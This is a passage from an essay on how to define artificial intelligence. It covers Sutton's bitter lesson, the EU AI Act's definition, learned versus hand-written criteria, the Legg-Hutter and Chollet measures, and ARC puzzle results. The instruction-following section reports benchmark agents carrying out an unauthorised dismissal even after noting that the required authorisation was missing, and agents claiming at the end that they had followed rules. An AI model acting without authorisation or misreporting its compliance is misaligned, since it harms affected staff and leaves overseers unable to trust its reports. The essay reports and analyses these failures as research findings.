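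### The bitter lesson

AlphaZero fits a pattern that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, describes in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that throughout seventy years of AI research, researchers have kept building their own knowledge into programs because it helps at once and feels satisfying. Available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge may be the only way to do better. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and before long a general method that can use more of it performs much better.

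One of Sutton's examples is a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge and much more computation. In vision, researchers once designed programs to look for edges or particular shapes, but later replaced them with networks that learn their own features. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge eventually holds a program back, because the contents of a mind are too complex to write down. He wants machines that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

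These examples are strong evidence for the engineering claim that learned criteria work better than hand-written ones, but weaker evidence that learning is what makes a system intelligent. Sutton credits two general methods, search and learning, and he counts Deep Blue as a victory for search in which learning played little part. Anyone who uses his essay to argue that intelligence requires learned criteria has to explain how Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without them.

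The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. He argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into work such as designing networks. Networks that recognise images, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it appears in another part of the picture. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected that Sutton's best examples come from areas with almost unlimited data. Built-in knowledge helps most when data are scarce, as in a hospital, which can't add patients the way a Go program can generate more games. Sutton could answer that people should still build in as little as they can, but his critics have shown that systems usually need some built-in knowledge.

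Sutton doubts that language models are a success for the bitter lesson, though their reliance on computing power might suggest it. They also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models learn to imitate what people would say, when they ought to learn from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has prepared its brain, and Karpathy thinks that training on human text does a similar job for a language model, if crudely.

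This disagreement has narrowed in practice, because developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In an April 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton themselves praised DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated another hundred million by trial and error. Such a system has learned both from people and from its own results, and it is hard to see why only the latter should count towards its intelligence.

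### How the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act adopts the OECD's idea that an AI system "infers" how to generate outputs. *Recital 12*, an introductory note to the Act, explains that inference includes the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, which is close to the idea of learning what matters. It also excludes systems that run only on rules written by people, which seems to fit that idea. But it counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI too, and people usually write the knowledge those approaches use.

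The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The adopted version explains that a system can qualify because of how people built it, even if it learns nothing once in use. The European Commission then goes through some borderline cases:

| Software | Status in the guidelines | Who supplied the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | AI | Specialists |
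| Chess program with minimax search and a hand-written evaluation | Given as an example of excluded "classical heuristics" | Programmers |
| Logistic regression as an optimisation method | Apparently excluded, though the wording is unclear | People list them, data weigh them |
| Forecast that averages last week's temperatures | Excluded as too simple | People |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | AI | Mostly training |

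On this reading, MYCIN would be an AI system even though specialists wrote all its rules, but Deep Blue probably would not. The lender's scorecard might fall outside the definition even though training set its weights, because the Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only "basic data processing". This matters to lenders because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The guidelines also seem inconsistent, since they list "search" among the techniques that make something AI but exclude the chess program. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The amendments to the Act that the Council of the European Union (2026) published don't change the definition.

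The OECD's definition is slightly broader. The OECD notes that systems vary in autonomy and adaptability, whereas the EU requires some autonomy. The OECD also expects the term to cover both machine learning and knowledge-based methods, and its definition does not exclude rules that people wrote. Neither body requires an AI system to learn its criteria. That is sensible for a law, since a bad expert system can harm a patient whether or not it is intelligent, but it means the legal definitions give the learning view little support.

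### Wrong criteria and borrowed objectives

A system that learns its own criteria can learn bad ones. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model learned rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew this was because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

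Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of ordinary patients die, and that 15% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care but only 5% do in intensive care. The records contain only the 5% and the 10%, so a model that fits them well will associate asthma with half the risk of death. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would deny patients with asthma the care that had kept their death rate low. The researchers suspected that their network had learned the same pattern but could not easily check, and decided it was too risky to use on patients.

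Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a model they could inspect. It replaces each *w* × *f* in the scoring function with a curve for that feature, adds a few terms for pairs of features, and sums the results. It was about as accurate as the best models that people couldn't inspect, and it again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This time, a doctor could see the asthma term and correct it.

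The asthma rule was a good criterion for the models' objective. They had to predict who had died under the care patients actually received, and asthma was associated with survival. But the hospitals wanted to know who would be in danger without that care. The failure therefore came partly from how people had specified the task, and better learning might not have helped.

Samuel's program depended on people for its objective in the same way. He fixed the weight for pieces himself because it defined the program's goal. He wrote that if the sign were reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. AlphaZero could likewise have learned to lose at chess. But it would be too strict to require that an intelligent system choose its own objective, since people did not choose to feel hunger or pain and can still be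 very intelligent about avoiding both.

Copies pose a more serious problem for the view. If someone typed AlphaZero's trained weights into another computer by hand, both machines would play the same moves, but only one would have learned anything. If intelligence depends on having learned one's criteria, the two machines differ in intelligence even though no test could tell them apart. A defender could reply that the training was the intelligent process and that both machines store its results. That is consistent, but it means that a finished chess program is no longer intelligent in its own right, however well it plays.

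### Running a program and following an instruction

Suppose that the lender gives its rulebook to a language model. People are still telling the system how to decide, but in ordinary language. A computer running the rule "refuse if income is below $42,000" compares two numbers, whereas a model given the rule "refuse anyone who could not comfortably afford the repayments" has to work out what counts as comfortable, and whether a student with a signed job offer qualifies. Turing's clerk, who may not depart from the book, would struggle to apply that rule unless someone had also written down what it meant.

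Language models had to learn to follow instructions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue text. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and trained it to give the kind of answers people preferred. People then preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models could also follow some instructions in other languages, although almost all the training examples were in English.

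Following a long set of instructions can require a good deal of understanding. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) placed AI agents in simulated offices with email, calendars and a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests were typically about 50 words long, and the handbook determined what counted as doing the job properly. In one task, an agent scheduling exit interviews for departing staff had to find out from a list of tickets who was due one, apply the handbook's rules, and take account of an email in which the handbook's author had changed some of those rules. At the end, the calendar had to contain its original 283 entries and exactly three new ones.

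Panavas and colleagues counted an attempt as a pass only if it met every criterion, and each task had about 13. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate, at 36.2%, and the best model from another developer passed 23.5%. Under such a strict standard, even small error rates lead to low pass rates. If an agent met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only 0.92¹³, or about 34%, of tasks. When the researchers allowed one mistake, the score of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 21.9% to about 46%. They compared the models with one another rather than with human employees, who also make mistakes when following long handbooks.

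Some of the failures would be strange in a person. One handbook allowed only two named staff members to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone immediately, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it looked for the written authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense, then mixed up two names in its reasoning and concluded that the financial controller had approved it. The agents usually found the right rule and could quote it, and they often reported at the end that they had followed it.

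Models have quickly become better at following large numbers of simple instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified keywords. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize repeated the test with newer models in 2026 and stated its finding in the title, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. But including a keyword takes very little interpretation. The handbook tasks, which leave much more for the agent to work out, were still difficult for the best models in the summer of 2026.

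Conflicting instructions are a further test, because a system has to recognise whose instructions should take priority. Developers usually put their standing instructions in a "system message", which the model receives before the user's messages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions, using rules about format and style that a program could check. Some models favoured the developer, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually obeyed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%, though they tried this on only four conflicts.

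Less relevant details can also decide which of several conflicting instructions a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on nearly 1.9 million replies. The outcome depended on whether an instruction came from the developer or the user, but also on its place in the conversation and on where one message ended and the next began. An employee who obeyed a different manager because someone split a memo in two would not seem to have understood the memo.

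These failures show that following instructions is a skill that systems can have to different degrees, unlike a processor's execution of code. They also weaken the idea that intelligence begins only where people stop supplying the criteria. The handbook agents had written criteria, yet their task took more understanding than choosing weights for 38 features of a checkers position. It matters more how much the instructions leave for the system to work out. Panavas and colleagues recommend that companies enforce their most important rules with ordinary code, outside the model. A few lines of code could have blocked the dismissal until one of the two authorised people approved it, but could not have scheduled the exit interviews.

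## Reaching goals and learning quickly: two formal definitions

An agent's pass rate on office tasks is too narrow to measure its intelligence. Two formal definitions are more general. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected the 70 or so definitions, measure how well an agent reaches goals in many different environments. François Chollet, a researcher at Google when he proposed his definition, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Deep Blue does badly on Legg and Hutter's definition because it can only play chess, and on Chollet's because its engineers supplied most of its skill.

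### The Legg-Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything the agent can act in that a computer could in principle simulate, such as a maze or a game of chess. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. It takes the place of an explanation of the goal, as a treat does in dog training. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

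The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. *K* is small if the same thing happens a trillion times, because a short loop can describe that, and large if events follow no pattern, because a program can do little better than list them.

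Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter also imagine a man who gives you $10 each time you say yes, but will shoot you if you say it in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent person might miss the pattern, say no and live. Yes was still the intelligent answer, and an agent that reasons this way does better on average because environments without the shooting are simpler and have more weight.

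The measure also needs unequal weights because, under the "no free lunch" theorems, no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible, and Legg and Hutter answered that their measure weights problems unequally.

They checked that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest. A better one keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation, and follows it nine times out of ten. This agent outranks Deep Blue, which cannot exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess. But the table-based agent doesn't remember its own last move, so it misses rewards that come only from alternating between two actions. It also can't plan. In one test environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns 1/32 in the first round and 1/64 in the second,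 or about 0.05 in total. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the second round earns 1/4. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two rewards climbs.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every environment a computer could simulate as possible, with a weight of 2^(−*K*). After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the others, dropping any that the observation contradicts. It then works through every future that could follow each action in the remaining environments, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average of future reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it can serve only as a standard of perfect behaviour.

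### Why the ranking depends on a language

Suppose the shortest descriptions of three environments are 3, 5 and 8 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256. (Real environments would need far longer descriptions.) A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.7 in all three.

| | *K* = 3 | *K* = 5 | *K* = 8 | Total | Total if every *K* is 5 |
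|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.004 | | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.066 |

The specialist wins, although it is useless in two of the three environments. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In another language, all three descriptions might be 5 bits long. Each environment would then weigh 1/32, and the generalist would win by 0.066 to 0.031, even though both agents behaved as before.

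Computer scientists can often ignore this, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator program. Switching languages changes *K* by at most the length of the translator, which hardly matters for a description a million bits long. But *K* is an exponent in the Legg-Hutter formula, so changes of no more than 3 bits were enough to reverse the ranking in the example. A 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

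In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how much the choice of language can matter. For any behaviour that brings in some reward, however little, such as always pressing the same button, one can construct a language in which a very simple environment gives that reward but permanently stops all reward if the agent does anything else. If that language sets the weights, an agent that only presses the button can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI that starts from the same language also keeps pressing, because it expects to lose all future reward if it does anything else, and so it never discovers its mistake. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

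Legg and Hutter had already seen the problem in 2007. The language belongs to a "reference machine", the imaginary computer that runs the programs. They suggested allowing only simple machines, for example by limiting the number of internal states and symbols, and expected the rankings of highly intelligent agents to be similar across such machines. This limit would probably exclude the button-pressing language, because someone has to rig it. But which machines count as simple also depends on how one describes them. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how hard they are to imitate, and proved that his method could not work.

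The objection doesn't apply to every pair of agents. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it ranks higher in every language, since all the weights are positive. The language can reverse the order only when each agent does better than the other in some environment, but most disputes about intelligence involve such pairs. For example, Deep Blue beats the table-keeping agent at chess and loses to it at nearly everything else.

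### Why nobody can compute it

No general procedure can find *K*. To know that a program is the shortest, you would have to know what all the shorter ones do, and some may run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell which programs will stop. So nobody can calculate the exact Legg-Hutter score of any real system.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, though in practice they can check for only some patterns. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather define intelligence properly and then look for good approximations.

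One approximation replaces *K* with a quantity that also counts the program's running time, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses this idea to grade the difficulty of letter-sequence puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. The C-Test gave reasonable results for people, but it tests only prediction, not action. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness ran learning algorithms in large numbers of randomly generated environments, and the more sophisticated algorithms generally scored higher. They still had to choose a language for generating the environments, so an approximation can avoid the second objection without avoiding the first.

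The reply about randomness defends the definition well as theory, but it helps less in judging whether one real system is more intelligent than another. Chen had that use in mind when asking whether researchers can afford to run a test.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the resources an agent uses to think out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the person. Slow learning lowers the score, since an agent earns less reward while it is finding out what to do. But an agent that knows what to do from the start loses no reward, even if others did all the work of finding out.

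### Chollet's measure

For Chollet, this head start is exactly what a measure of intelligence should correct for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, people can "buy" as much skill as they like for a system. IBM bought Deep Blue's skill with hand-coding, and DeepMind bought AlphaZero's with practice games. Neither purchase shows how the system would manage a task for which nobody had prepared it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. For a chosen set of tasks,

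intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

The sum is over the courses of training that succeed, and the terms are as follows:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as success on a task, and ω is the value that people place on reaching it.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one course of training that brings the system up to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. A course that fails adds nothing.
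- *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the shortest successful program that is still missing when one has the system's starting state and the shortest program that fits the training perfectly. It is zero if the final test only repeats the training.
- *P*, for priors, is the share of the successful program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *E*, for experience, is the share that the training data supply. Irrelevant data add nothing, and neither do data that repeat what the system already knows.

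The score goes up when the test differs more from the training, and down when the system starts with more knowledge or needs more data. *ARCLE* (2024), a paper on training agents to solve Chollet's puzzles, also points this out. Suppose two systems reach the same level on a task, so a test of skill alone would rank them equal. The task has a *GD* of 0.5, both systems start with a *P* of 0.1, and we ignore ω, θ and *p*. The first system needs few examples, so its *E* is 0.15 and its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.15) = 2. The second needs many more, so its *E* is 0.9 and its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

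This formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it has the same two problems as the Legg-Hutter measure. People also have to choose the tasks and decide what each is worth. Chollet accepts that because he wants to compare machines with people on the kind of problem that people can solve, not measure intelligence over all conceivable environments. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker knows of theoretical work on generalisation but has never heard of anyone measuring it.

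### The ARC puzzles

Chollet made a set of puzzles based on the ideas behind his formula, rather than trying to calculate it. The set is called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and its original version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

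In one puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, the input grid is always 3 × 3 and the output grid is 9 × 9. The large grid has one 3 × 3 block for each cell of the small grid. If the cell is coloured, its block contains a copy of the whole small grid. Otherwise, the block is blank. For example, if the small grid shows a plus sign, the solver should draw a large plus made of five small ones. There are 10⁸¹ ways to fill a 9 × 9 grid with ten colours, so a random guess is almost certain to be wrong.

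ARC's puzzles keep the bottom of Chollet's fraction small. Each has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples, so memorising old answers helps little. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and whether two things are the same. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger compare a puzzle to science in miniature, because the solver observes, forms a theory and applies it. But ARC doesn't measure *P* or *E*. It only limits what the solver can learn during the test, and the solver's builders decide what happens before it.

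ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder. Its designers removed the puzzles that a program could solve by brute force, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. They also tested the puzzles on people, who could usually solve them. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,000 training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and 240 hidden ones. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and every cell must be right. In the competition, entries have twelve hours for the 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each, and run on four modest graphics processors with no internet access.

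### From 24% to 91%

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) recounts that neural networks became the leading approach to ARC in 2024, when the record on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. Entrants scored lower on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered in 2025 and that the best reached only 24%.

The 2025 winners were two NVIDIA researchers, competing as NVARC, who scored 24.03%. Before the competition, they trained a language model with four billion weights, small by current standards, on large numbers of artificial puzzles. During the test, the model trained a little more on the examples in the hidden puzzles, a method called test-time training. NVARC combined this model with a much smaller network that improves its answer in repeated passes. The solution cost about $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025),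 the foundation that runs the competition. Outside the competition's limits, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at about $30.

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. Three other teams passed 85%, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page had given as the target for the private puzzles. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

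*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading 2026 entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model work on a puzzle separately. Each writes a program that might express the puzzle's rule, runs it and tests the result. Another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The model, an open one from the Qwen family, has 176 billion weights. To fit it onto the competition's hardware, the developers removed parts of the network and stored many of the remaining weights in three bits each. They also used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on one of the submissions they selected. Frieder credits the score to many such choices together rather than to any single idea.

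The main theme of 2025 was already what Chollet and Knoop's report calls the "refinement loop", in which a system writes a candidate rule, checks it against the examples and tries again. The loop can help a weak model as well as a strong one. In an experiment from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a language model solved 2 of 60 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles unaided, and an evolutionary search over programs solved 4 more.

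### A solver without a neural network

AlexNot, which Case and Danger released in 2026, searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, without using a neural network. It starts with candidate programs, keeps and varies the better ones, and prefers those that describe the examples most compactly, counting both program length and mistakes. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search, using the basic ideas about objects and numbers that all the puzzles draw on.

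AlexNot scored 13.33% on the 120 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of solving 16. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, which is more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. The score is close to third place in the 2025 competition, but the comparison is loose because competition entries are scored on hidden puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones. AlexNot and NVARC also seem to solve different puzzles. When Case and Danger combined them, the result scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

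A score of 91.25% is much better, and Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic methods. But AlexNot shows that a system can learn symbolic rules. Specialists had to write MYCIN's rules one at a time, but nobody wrote the programs that AlexNot found, and a person can still read them. People supplied only the building blocks, much as Samuel supplied the features for his checkers program. Whether rules are written by hand or learned is therefore a separate question from whether a system uses symbols or neural networks.

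### Whether the winners are efficient

All the entries met the competition's limits on time and hardware, and their three minutes per puzzle are not far from the 2.3 minutes that people took. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and treats solving problems efficiently as part of intelligence. But Chollet's formula counts knowledge and experience and has no term for time or money. A solver can be cheap to run because its makers built a great deal of knowledge and experience into it beforehand.

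By that standard, entries built on large language models look inefficient. NVARC's model was trained on artificial puzzles of the same kind, and Frieder's entry started from a model already trained on a vast amount of text and code. Some of that material may have come from ARC itself. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched the digit 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The foundation concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model's training and that this was helping models solve the puzzles, though it could not determine by how much.

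Defenders of the large models can fairly point out that *E* includes only relevant information. Most text has nothing to do with coloured grids, so a model's relevant experience may be much smaller than its training data, though nobody knows how large it is.

Other researchers have worked without the head start. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and is not trained before the test. It learns each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples in about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone in an hour and a half. It reached only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers learning from few examples the most important unsolved problem in AI. But Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on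 the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

Under Chollet's formula, one of these small models could score higher than a winner, depending on each model's *P* + *E*. Suppose that all puzzles have the same *GD* and value, and that a small model solves 20% of them with a *P* + *E* of 0.1. Its average score is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 times *GD*. A large model that solves 90% with a *P* + *E* of 0.9 scores only 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 times *GD*. If the large model's *P* + *E* were 0.3, it would score higher than the small one, at 3 times *GD*. These values of *P* + *E* are invented, and no one can supply real ones.

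In 2025 ARC Prize said that reaching the target score on this kind of puzzle had become mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the efficiency gap would still take new scientific ideas. The 2026 results support the first claim. The pruning, compression and many small improvements that Frieder describes are largely engineering, and they give little reason to think that the entry learns from less information than earlier systems did. The leading entries have the skill that ARC-AGI-2 tests for, but it is doubtful that they acquired it efficiently in Chollet's sense.

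A correct grid may not even show that the solver has acquired the skill. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to ARC-AGI-1, which the best models have nearly mastered, and asks whether a system that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones. A person who had understood the plus made of pluses could do the same with a cross, or spot someone else's mistake. (ARC-AGI-3, a later test, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.)

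### A system that knows everything and learns nothing

A system that already has every skill and never learns another could score as high as AIXI on the Legg-Hutter measure. An agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, so it must respond to what it observes, but a fixed table listing the best action for every possible history would be enough. Legg and Hutter accept this, and answered the objection based on Block's lookup table by saying that they don't care how an agent produces its success.

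Chollet's formula gives the same system zero. The system starts with the whole of every successful program, so *P* is 1 and *GD* is 0, and its score on every task is 0 / (1 + 0). Chollet applies "intelligent" to the system that learns, not to the skilled program it produces, so a machine that could cure diseases and win at chess can score zero, perverse as that sounds. By the same distinction, the intelligence behind the two copies of AlphaZero was in the program that learned chess, and both finished players are products of it, no matter who typed in the weights.

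The two definitions agree more about machines that people could build. Nobody can list every task in advance, let alone store the answers, so an agent that does well in a very wide range of environments will have to learn in many of them. The definitions still differ over a language model that has trained on most of what people have written and then keeps its weights fixed. It performs a great many tasks well, which is most of what Legg and Hutter's definition requires, but Chollet would first want to know how much of each task was in the training data. An employer with a known list of jobs has little reason to care, but the answer matters a great deal to anyone who needs help with a problem that nobody has seen before.

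## The view that intelligence is the capacity to improve oneself

Anyone working on a problem that nobody has seen before has to learn along the way, usually with too little information and time. On one view, intelligence is the ability to do this. By that standard, a clumsy machine that keeps improving is more intelligent than one that performs well but never changes, though the latter may be very useful.

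### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. A program that sorts a list has both. Wang classes such sorting as computation and denies that it is even a low level of intelligence, no matter how fast the program runs.

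An intelligent system has limited speed and memory, so it must decide how to use them. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a correct answer may be useless if it comes too late. The system must also be open, meaning that it doesn't rule out any task or fact it is able to take in, including facts that contradict what it believes. A doctor in an emergency department works under all these conditions, but the lender's scorecard doesn't, because it accepts only loan applications.

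Wang says a system adapts when it uses its past experience to predict what will happen and to decide how to use its limited resources, whether or not the attempt succeeds. For example, a driver who has learned that a road is clear at eight in the morning has adapted, even if a burst water main blocks it the next day.

On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which in animals is called instinct. Wang thinks intelligence has the advantage where conditions change but are still partly predictable. Instinct is simpler and more efficient where little changes, and neither helps where nothing is predictable. He likewise says that NARS, his own reasoning system, is the wrong choice when an engineer already has an efficient method for the job.

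The definition explains why it seems wrong to call AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, perfectly intelligent. Wang observes that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by working through every possibility, and that every intelligence test he knows of has a stated or implied time limit.

Adaptation in this sense can make a system worse, so it is not quite the same as self-improvement. A system can also adapt without changing everything about itself. For example, NARS changes its beliefs, goals and skills, but its rules of inference are mostly built in.

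### Why Sutton thinks learning can't stop

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that even a very well-trained system must keep learning. They say the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents with minds of their own. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation. It can be a good one only for the part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to revise it when it moves to another part.

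Javed's example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of how one's body is positioned. At first they can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a way of walking that had worked for decades.

The interviewers objected that some self-driving cars learned mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differed from real roads, and that an agent should make and correct its own. This is a good argument for learning in use, though the cars also show how far learning beforehand can go. Javed accepts that, and objects only to stopping there. (He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that don't stop.)

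Their design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that an agent can start and later stop, such as shaking a rattle until it sounds. In a May 2026 lecture, which The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described it as setting itself problems. MIT CSAIL, which hosted the lecture, lists five steps in OaK, and a baby with a rattle can illustrate them:

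1. The agent creates a new feature, such as the sound of the rattle.
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that solves the problem, in this case shaking.
4. It learns to predict what the option leads to, perhaps that a parent looks round.
5. It uses the prediction to plan, and shakes the rattle when it wants attention.

The agent can then build further features on these, so its concepts become more abstract without anyone listing them. Sutton hopes the core of such a design could fit in about five pages of code, which would be an extreme application of the bitter lesson.

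Neural networks are bad at this kind of learning, because training on new examples can destroy what they learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The simple learning rule that could have served Samuel's checkers program shows how OaK is supposed to avoid it:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × feature

OaK gives every weight its own step size and learns the step sizes too. Suppose the error is 2 and two features both equal 1. With a shared step size of 0.05, both weights change by 0.1, even though the first may hold something well established and the second may concern something the agent has just encountered. With separate step sizes of 0.001 and 0.2, the first weight changes by only 0.002 and the second by 0.4.

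A network can also lose its plasticity, becoming poor at learning anything new after long training. Sutton's group has an algorithm for this, continual backprop, which keeps adding units with fresh random weights. Sutton told the podcast that forgetting is "totally curable". He was more cautious in the lecture, where he said that the field does not yet have reliable continual learning and that this was the main reason he couldn't show OaK working on a large scale.

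### Four levels of self-optimisation

A system can optimise itself at four levels, from its parameters up to its objective.

| Level | System that changes it | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Samuel's program, adjusting its weights | The learning rule |
| Criteria | Samuel's program, swapping features in and out | The list of 38 features |
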